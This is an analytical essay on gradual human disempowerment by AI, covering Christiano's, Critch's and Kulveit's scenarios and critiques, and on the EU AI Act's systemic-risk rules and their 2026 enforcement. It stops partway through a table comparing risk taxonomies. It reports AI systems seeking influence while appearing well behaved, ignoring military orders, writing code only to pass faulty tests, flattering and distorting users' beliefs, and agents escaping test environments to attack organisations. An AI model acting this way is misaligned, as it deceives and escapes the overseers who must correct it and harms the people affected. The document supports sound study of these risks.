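A society could also lose control of its future without collapsing. Power stations, shops and parliaments might keep working while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about running them. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Sienicki and Sienicki define influence as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how society uses AI. The loss would be existential only if it were permanent.

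### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this might happen. One, the "whimper", begins with goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning is good at these because a system can try many strategies and keep the ones that score well. It could learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, since each attempt soon succeeds or fails. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good.

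Institutions would therefore pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer might at first do so by preventing crime. As the AI improved, it would discover that suppressing complaints and hiding failures worked better. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and advisers would convince investors that their money was changing the world when it was not.

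For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to do this too, and would have to judge that AI by yet another measure. Because many people would be getting richer, even experts might disagree about whether anything was wrong. In Vaid's programming experiments, some agents wrote code only to satisfy a faulty test, which is a small version of the first step.

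The "bang" requires AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because people give more work to those that perform well. Testing for good behaviour may favour systems that are best at appearing well behaved. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

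These systems would be useful and look harmless until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few would stop cooperating. The disruption would push others into conditions they had not encountered in training, and the failures would cascade. Afterwards, people would still face powerful systems that they could not remove. People might also lose control without a visible disaster. Military leaders, for example, could issue an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

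The whimper is systemic by cause, because poor measures and competition can produce it even if no AI system seeks power. The bang is also systemic by spread. The whimper can lead to the bang, because as people hand over more decisions in pursuit of measured goals, they leave more for influence-seeking systems to take.

### Many users and many systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), describes the use of AI as delegation. One or many people may delegate to one or many systems. Most technical safety research had studied one person delegating to one system. Critch and Krueger expected that situation to be short-lived for any powerful AI, because other people would want a share of control, the owners would want to sell copies, and rivals would build their own.

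Critch and Krueger illustrate the danger with a thought experiment in which half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but people could also pollute the environment or fight for power faster than anyone could agree on rules. Giving everyone a powerful, obedient AI system might have a similar effect. Critch and Krueger do not predict whether people would coordinate in time, and they give historical examples of both outcomes.

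Economic displacement and enfeeblement are two of the social conditions that Critch and Krueger warn about. In economic displacement, companies that run without people come to dominate mining, manufacturing and finance, and trade mostly with one another. Humans then lose their bargaining power because the companies do not need them as workers or customers. Such an economy could become "prepotent", meaning that it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. Its waste or use of resources could kill people as a side effect, since humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Enfeeblement means that people become physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span to detect it.

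### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, turned economic displacement into a story:

1. Competing firms sell AI assistants that recommend profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate make deals faster. Their rivals fall behind unless they do the same.
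3. Automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until their network, the production web, can run without anything from outside.
4. Software and robots replace nearly all the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become plentiful and very cheap.
5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and courts see no harm to consumers because prices are so low.
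6. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Eventually humans die out.

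In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep the companies' business, and countries with strict rules relax them to keep up with countries that attract more of the companies. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result no matter which people, companies or machines carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

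In the story, competition to produce more keeps the process going. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough. An AI system is aligned, in the usual sense, if it does what the people it works for want. Suppose ten companies each have a perfectly loyal AI adviser, and each board asks whether to keep a human check that delays every contract by two days. Each adviser truthfully answers that the company will lose business if it alone keeps the check. All ten companies drop it, although every board would have preferred that all ten keep it. Like the companies that skip safety tests, the boards need a way to bind one another, and their advisers' loyalty does not provide one. Critch wants both aligned systems and rules that reduce the competitive pressure.

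The story depends on companies quickly adopting whatever is most efficient. A review published with Critch's post objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. It is also unclear how much competition would disadvantage companies that look after people. Suppose companies that reinvest all their income grow 10,000-fold. Companies that start with the same wealth and earn the same rate of return, but spend part of their income on human welfare, would grow less, and the difference would depend on the share they spend.

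| Share of income spent on people | Growth | Size compared with companies that reinvest everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,310-fold | 63% |
| 20% | 1,585-fold | 16% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

In an economy that large, 5 percent of income might support everyone comfortably, and the companies that paid it would still be major competitors. Delay could be a bigger disadvantage than spending, because a company that waits for human approval may lose every contract that goes to the fastest bidder, even if the approval costs little.

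### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument beyond the economy in 2025. It has four premises:

- Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas survive only if people adopt and repeat them.
- AI could remove most of this need by doing the same things better or more cheaply.
- Competition rewards the companies, states and cultural producers that replace people.
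- Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in the others.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises the conclusion as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Unlike Christiano's "bang" scenario, this drift doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

The link between work, tax and the state shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 15 percent. AI then doubles national income but replaces most workers. The government can spend $10 billion either on training, which would raise wages by 10 percent, or on power stations for data centres, which would raise capital income by 5 percent. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

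| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax from capital | 60 | 270 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 75% | 18% |
| Extra revenue from training | 18 | 6 |
| Extra revenue from power stations | 3 | 13.5 |

A government might find that, before AI, training workers more than pays for itself within a year while building power stations does not, and that AI reverses this. If the government cared only about revenue, it would shift spending from training workers to powering machines. Wages would then fall further behind, and owners of AI companies would have more money to spend on lobbying and on media that present the change as sensible. Voters might object less, which would make it easier to cut spending on workers again.

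*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain that ends with people unable to afford basic needs. But people could lose influence without becoming poor. The government in the table collects $330 billion after automation, up from $240 billion before, so it could pay generous benefits to citizens who have little say in its decisions.

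*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has less reason to look after its people. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for public jobs and services while rulers kept most political power. Those two countries are better examples of people living comfortably without political influence. Norwegians, whose country was a stable democracy before it found oil, have kept both their comfort and their influence.

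The paper proposes that governments introduce the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. The timing makes sense, but a tax on AI would also make the state rely more on AI for its income. Whether citizens kept their influence would depend on who controlled the money.

Elected governments respond to votes as well as revenue. Pensioners earn few wages, yet politicians work hard to please them because they vote. The argument therefore holds only if votes would lose their power too. That might happen if AI systems under someone else's control replaced the officials who count votes, the police who enforce court rulings and the soldiers who could refuse an illegal order.

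### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group in power. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI were aligned, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

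His economic argument is that if wages disappear and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. Aligned AI could invest their money for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them, or competition among easily copied systems could drive those wages down to the cost of running them. People with money would also decide which films, news and ideas were worth producing. Owners of capital would therefore keep their influence even if most people lost theirs.

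Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they did not need. He does not see how this would disempower the leaders themselves. A few countries and companies would control the most advanced AI, and the dozens of people in charge could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading. If they learned that they would all lose power, they would have a strong reason to cooperate and the technical means to do so.

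Defenders of the argument reply to each point. Ownership lasts only as long as a state enforces it, and someone who loses their savings when nobody will pay for human labour cannot start again by finding a job. Consumers' tastes come largely from the culture around them, so producers who control most of that culture can change what consumers demand. A government's AI might be aligned with the institution instead of any person in it, and a minister who asked it to change direction could be blocked by every rule and department.

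Defenders cite the British monarchy as an example of authority without power. The government acts in the King's name, but he has almost no say in what it does. The example is less helpful for explaining how power is lost, because English kings knew they were losing it and some fought to keep it. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne to an invasion that leading politicians had invited.

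Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. If it means that each system does what its user asks, all ten boards can have aligned advisers and still drop a check they all want to keep. If it means that AI systems together protect humanity's long-term interests, alignment prevents gradual disempowerment by definition, but building such systems would require solving the coordination problem Critch describes. Davidson's argument about leaders is stronger because it gives a reason to expect cooperation even under the first definition. It works best if only a few people need to agree and each can verify that the others are keeping the agreement.

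Davidson also questions whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. He argues that millions of capable systems would be working on alignment and might soon solve it. If they sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. He allows for a middle case, in which the systems don't care enough to help but don't hide anything either. He adds that people would have time to study a gradual problem and respond to it. He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be wise, much as few people would want a ten-year-old to run a country.

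Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who hand over more control get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own goals. More cautious people keep their savings and remain doubtful, but they start fewer companies and become a shrinking minority. Nobody is forced to give up power in this scenario, and truthful AI is available to those who want it.

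### Resistance and slow adoption

Another objection, from Jedlička, is that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička expects protest movements, counter-movements and political conflict, with different results in different countries. People's expectations could matter as much as the technology, as they do in a bank run. Jedlička suggests the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived.

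A small calculation shows why this omission matters. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), though they offer it only as conceptual shorthand. Suppose people lose 0.1 of their influence directly, and each loss leads to a further change *g* times as large. The total loss is then

0.1 / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.4, the total is about 0.17, so losses in different areas can reinforce one another without adding up to a complete loss. If *g* is 0.9, the total is 1 and people lose everything. If each loss provokes a backlash that recovers half of it, *g* is −0.5 and the total is only about 0.07. Kulveit's fourth premise is that *g* is positive, but the conclusion requires it to be large.

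Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be either. Some forms would weaken as AI improved. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and mass refusal can bring down a government that needs clerks and soldiers. If AI replaced those people, they would lose much of this power along with their jobs. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the losses are still small and fewer people feel a need to resist.

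The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the change will be fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations adapt to use it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. They also think companies have a commercial reason to keep control, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

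This challenges the premise that competition rewards replacing people. The objection is strongest where mistakes are obvious and the company that makes them bears the losses. It is weaker for Christiano's proxies, where the damage is slow or falls on somebody else. The commercial reason for a human check also weakens as AI becomes more reliable. A bank may keep someone to review loans if they find an error in one of every 50, but perhaps not if they find one in every 50,000.

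Individuals have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users in 2025 for ChatGPT alone. That figure does not measure how far organisations have changed the way they make decisions, the slower process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it would not remove the incentives that drive the change.

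### Delegation and influence

Sharma and colleagues provide some of the first large-scale evidence on how people hand decisions to AI. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with its own, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution. In others, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answers word for word. A few later regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

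Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At close to that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of these cases daily. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may partly reflect a change in who sent feedback, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

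Users also rated these conversations more highly than average. Training AI to win approval may therefore encourage the behaviour that users later regret, a small example of Christiano's problem with proxies. However, the study mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, not actual harm, and it did not examine companies or governments. As one possible connection to Kulveit's argument, Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less faithfully.

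They also explain why relying on AI does not always mean losing influence. Someone who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars but can still choose where to go. A person with no time to write to the council about a plan to clear a forest might ask an AI to write the letter. This saves them time if the letter expresses their view, but if it expresses a different one, they have lost some influence over the decision, even though they still know how to write a letter.

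The same distinction applies to institutions. Suppose a city council lets an AI system write its bus timetables. The councillors decide that every district needs a late bus, check that the timetable includes one and can change supplier if it does not. They have delegated the task but still control its purpose. Now suppose the contract rewards the system only for carrying more passengers per bus. The system cuts late buses to the outer districts, and the council no longer employs anyone who could write an alternative. AI writes all the timetables in both cases, so its share of the work does not show whether the council still decides what the buses are for. The same is true of a company's figures for the share of its work that AI leads.

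*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* identifies three abilities people need: to understand what a system will do, to tell it what they want, and to regain control if either of those fails. The council with the badly written contract has lost the ability to regain control, and perhaps the ability to understand what the system will do.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a state might lose all three while its citizens kept the vote. Officials come to see human debate as slow and inefficient, so they delegate more to AI. People then get worse at making decisions for lack of practice, which makes further delegation look reasonable. Eventually nobody can challenge the results. The paper presents each step as leading to the next but does not measure how often it would. A legislature could prevent this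 by keeping enough trained staff to check and reverse the AI's decisions, though it would have to pay for skills it rarely used.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Christiano said that if people waited too long, they would have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers and would have no other way to get it done. Together, the AI workers would also be powerful enough to stop people from taking the work back. A city council that uses AI to run its buses is a long way from that position, and it could find out how far by running them without the AI for a week.

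## What "systemic risk" means in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act treats systemic risk as a property of individual AI models, whereas the mechanisms described so far mostly arise between systems, companies or governments. If a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright. The European Commission's AI Office enforces both sets of rules.

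### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high ...", has a significant impact on the EU's single market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Article 51 contains the rules for classifying models.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard rises as these models improve, so a capability that qualifies today may not qualify later.

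The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) consider three readings in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Under the first, a risk counts only if no models except the most advanced can pose it. This covers almost nothing, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Under the second, a risk counts if the most advanced models share the capability behind it, which covers almost everything, because nearly all language models can write persuasive text. The third reading falls between these two, and counts a risk if its level, meaning the combined probability and severity of harm, is significantly higher in the most advanced models.

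Hacker and colleagues prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the reading about levels prevails. That reading fits the Act's general definition of risk, and the AI Office assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond ordinary text or image generation. An example with invented numbers shows that this reading can have odd results.

| Expected harm in a year | From older models | From the most advanced models | Specific to high-impact capabilities? |
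|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a pathogen | €10 million | €200 million | Yes |
| False medical advice | €900 million | €950 million | No |

The false advice does far more harm, but it fails the test because better models barely change it.

Under the market clause, a risk can affect the market either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If "market" refers only to commerce, the risk of AI-written propaganda damaging an election might not count as systemic if it cost businesses nothing. Lawmakers may have included the clause because they passed the Act under the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. Hacker and colleagues argue for a wider reading, in which the market includes the legal rights that help constitute it, though they admit the wording does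 not settle the matter.

The value chain consists of the companies that build on a model and the customers they serve. If a software firm uses a model to build a tool that ranks patients by urgency, and 300 hospitals buy the tool, a flaw in the model can reach all 300. This is a common-mode failure, like the CrowdStrike outage, and the clause does not require any hospital's failure to cause further failures. The clause fits less well when harm passes between companies that do not supply each other, for example from one company's trading agent to a rival's.

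### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if technical assessment shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) in total. If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach this total in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

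Developers can dispute the result by arguing to the Commission that their model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk (Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). Hacker and colleagues go further and read the Act as requiring proof of both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. Otherwise, they point out, an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky just for being advanced. Article 51 seems to favour the simpler view that high-impact capabilities are enough, since a model has to meet only one of the listed conditions.

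The threshold dates from 2023, and by Carey's count about 25 models had passed it by 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for these models, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

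The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new law. In September 2026 it was still 10²⁵. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change the threshold or the definition of systemic risk.

The fixed threshold fits the definition less well over time, because the definition depends on which models are the most advanced. As computing gets cheaper, more models pass 10²⁵ training operations without being at that level. Better methods also let developers build capable models with less training, and some models improve by computing for longer after training, when they answer a question. The threshold can therefore cover models that the definition excludes and miss others that it includes. Raising it to 10²⁶ would release some of the ordinary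 models it now covers, but it would still miss an unusually efficient model that needed only 5 × 10²⁴.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts completed in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. An appendix separates the essential characteristics of a systemic risk from those that merely contribute to one.

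| Characteristic | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | The risk comes from what the most advanced models can do |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Essential | The models reach widely, or foreseeably harm health, safety, rights or society |
| Propagation at scale | Essential | The harm can travel down the value chain |
| Capability-dependent | Contributing | The risk grows as models become more capable |
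| Reach-dependent | Contributing | The risk grows as more people use the model |
| High velocity | Contributing | Harm may develop faster than people can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | The harm can set off other harms |
| Difficult to reverse | Contributing | People may be unable to undo the harm |
| Asymmetric impact | Contributing | A few people or events can do very large damage |

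The essential characteristics repeat the Act's definition. Cascades, which are central to much of the writing on banks and power grids, appear only among the contributing characteristics, so a risk can qualify without causing any further failure. But if simple household agents destabilised an electricity grid, as in the scenario from Darius and colleagues, the failure would not qualify however far it cascaded, because a link to advanced capabilities is essential.

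European law thus defines systemic risk mainly by capability and scale. It covers spread mostly in the sense of one model being distributed to many users. The definition also leaves out risks whose causes are systemic, such as the competitive pressure that leads developers to cut tests. The law's duties still affect that pressure because they bind every developer above the threshold, much as a fine for skipping tests changes the choice for all four companies in a race.

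The Code also lists four specified risks, which developers of these models must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.
- Cyber offence, in which a model carries out attacks on computer systems or helps attackers.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model helps to distort what people believe or do on a large scale.

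The drafters disagreed about how far to go beyond extreme dangers of this kind. Threats to fundamental rights were more likely to harm people soon, but including them made the cost of compliance harder to predict. The final version requires developers to consider rights when they look for additional risks, but it does not list discrimination as a specified risk. Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap and doubt that companies will examine such harms as closely as the four specified risks.

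### Banks, platforms and AI models

EU law had already used the term twice, in financial regulation and in the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

| Law | How it identifies systemic risk | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board (2010) | Disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy | The board, which watches for risks across the whole financial system |
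| Digital Services Act | An open list of harms, with no general definition | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| AI Act | A definition tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Developers of models in the category |

While the financial rule defines systemic risk by the system that might fail, the Digital Services Act focuses on services large enough to affect society. Providers of these services must assess illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and harm to public health, minors and people at risk of gender-based violence.

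Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform does not leave the category just because someone launches a more advanced one, and the harm needs no separate effect on the market. They also note that harm on a platform spreads among users, while the AI Act deals with harm that moves from a model into the products built on it. But critics of the Digital Services Act complain that its list of risks is open and has no core definition, so political pressure and negotiation with platforms may decide what counts.

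The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can treat the same harm differently. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 produced false information at a rate of 40 percent, and the more advanced GPT-4 at 29 percent. If errors become rarer as models improve, it is hard to call them a risk specific to the most advanced models, as the AI Act's definition requires, unless people trust those models so much more that the total harm rises. The Digital Services Act applies when a very large search engine shows users false AI-written claims about an election candidate, however advanced the model is.

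Hacker and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers discrimination, even though the evidence on whether bias grows with model size is mixed. They argue partly that people use the most advanced models more widely. This part of the argument is weak, because wide use concerns a model's reach, and the definition also requires a connection to its capabilities.

A company may also fall under both laws, for example by putting an AI model into a social network. Under a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, such a company is presumed to meet its AI Act duties by managing risks under the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks arise that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced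 sexualised images of people without their consent. The model made the images and the platform distributed them, so assessing either one alone would have underestimated the harm.

They propose that lawmakers delete the requirement of an impact on the Union market and stop limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models. The Act would then state separately which models carry the heavier duties. Lawmakers could still choose those models by computing power, test results, release date or company size. They might do this to spare small companies, to give developers a clear rule or to focus on the most likely sources of harm. The choice would not imply that other models cannot cause harm.

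If lawmakers kept the present threshold for duties, this amendment would mainly change what companies have to assess and would have little effect on which companies are regulated. The false medical advice in the earlier example would count as a systemic risk because of its scale, even though older models give nearly as much of it.

### Certainty before harm

Carey argues that the Act's use of the term creates more uncertainty than it resolves, partly because the law turns unsettled science into fixed rules. Carey compares this to EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which lawmakers based on the idea that sparing small fish would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because those fish were more likely to produce large fish in future. Similarly, a numerical threshold based on past AI models may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A small model that runs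 critical infrastructure could be more dangerous than a large one that does not.

Carey also objects that companies help to decide what they must control. They took part in drafting the Code, alongside academics and civil society groups, and they carry out most of the risk assessments. They may therefore favour risks that technical tests can measure, which could explain why the Code gives less weight to fundamental rights. But they also know the most about their models, so their involvement does not prove that they shaped the Code in their own interest.

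The last objection is that the Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models, while much of the harm depends on the system, the finished product in which people use the model. A model may be safe in a chat window but dangerous when a company connects it to a power station's controls. Unless a system falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories, its maker has few duties beyond transparency. In July 2026 the European Union partly addressed this by making the AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but it did not extend the systemic-risk duties to systems.

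Carey is more convincing about what counts as a systemic risk than about who must comply. A developer can estimate a training run's computation before starting it, and so can know whether the presumption will apply. It remains unclear which harms, beyond the four on the list, the developer must then look for.

That early knowledge is also the best argument for a definition based on capability, because regulators can apply it before anyone is harmed. They can learn how widely people use a model, or how its failures cascade, only after companies have adopted it. By then, the model may already have helped someone make a biological weapon, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), nobody can recall the copies.

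The argument supports capability as a reason to begin checking a model, but it does not justify treating computation as proof of danger. A model that lacks capability can still become dangerous through use, so a regulator needs another way to find such models.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The model is cheap and mediocre, but 20,000 businesses rely on it, including hospitals and payment companies. A rival trains one of the world's most capable models with 10²⁶ operations but sells access to only 50 customers.

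| | Weak model, many users | Frontier model, few users |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | No | Yes |
| Significant impact on the market | Likely, because of its reach | Possible, through foreseeable harm |
| Risk specific to high-impact capabilities | Doubtful | Likely |
| Heavier duties | Only if the Commission designates the model | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |

Article 51 lets the Commission designate a weak model as having systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII include reach, with 10,000 registered business users as a benchmark. But the developer could reply that Article 3(65) requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which its model lacks. If that argument succeeded, the power to designate a model for its impact would be nearly useless against the widely used models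 it seems to fit best. The Act does not clearly resolve this conflict.

Other rules may fill the gap. Many tools that create fake nude pictures of real people use image models well behind the frontier. The EU banned such AI systems outright from 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such tools off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A specific ban works for a harm that lawmakers have already recognised, but it would not help with an unexpected fault that stopped all 20,000 businesses on the same morning.

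The frontier model is easier to classify. It has only fifty customers, but one of them could use it to attack thousands of computers, and the definition requires only that harm *can* spread at scale. Classification is harder if the developer has no customers yet, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company's most capable model might therefore fall outside the rules while its own staff are testing it, even if the model has internet access.

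### Enforcement since August 2026

That gap became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in mid-July had left a closed test environment. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

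The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers of these models, so he probably has more direct knowledge of the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement of the Act that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

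More than 30 companies received requests. Some questions were about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

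The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but by October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. In November the Commission further asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

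Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, and the proceedings were still pending on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

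The incidents clearly involve the kinds of risk on the Code's list, since the agents escaped control and attacked computer systems. However, it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and lawyers disagree about the Act's scope (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal work could be one way around the research exemption.

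Proving such a failure would require good evidence from inside the companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, along with researchers and two members of the European Parliament, warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

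The known attacks hit four organisations and none caused a wider system to fail, so a financial regulator would hardly call them a systemic event. Under the AI Act, a developer can break the law well before a systemic event occurs, by failing to assess or reduce the risk. But if the research exemption covers these tests, those duties would begin only when a model reached the market, and these agents escaped earlier, during testing.

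## The main taxonomies compared on the same cases

The EU's four specified risks are one way to classify the dangers of AI. Researchers have published dozens of others, and the same event can be a systemic risk in one, a malfunction in another and missing from a third. Some of these differences reflect disagreements about the world, but many arise because the researchers were asking different questions.

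### What each taxonomy sorts by

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms by accountability. They adapted the fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to cover every way a system could fail. Their tree starts with AI having harmed a whole society and branches on up to five yes-or-no questions, mostly about the people who created the AI. The type of harm depends on which question is the first to be answered "no".

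| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference |
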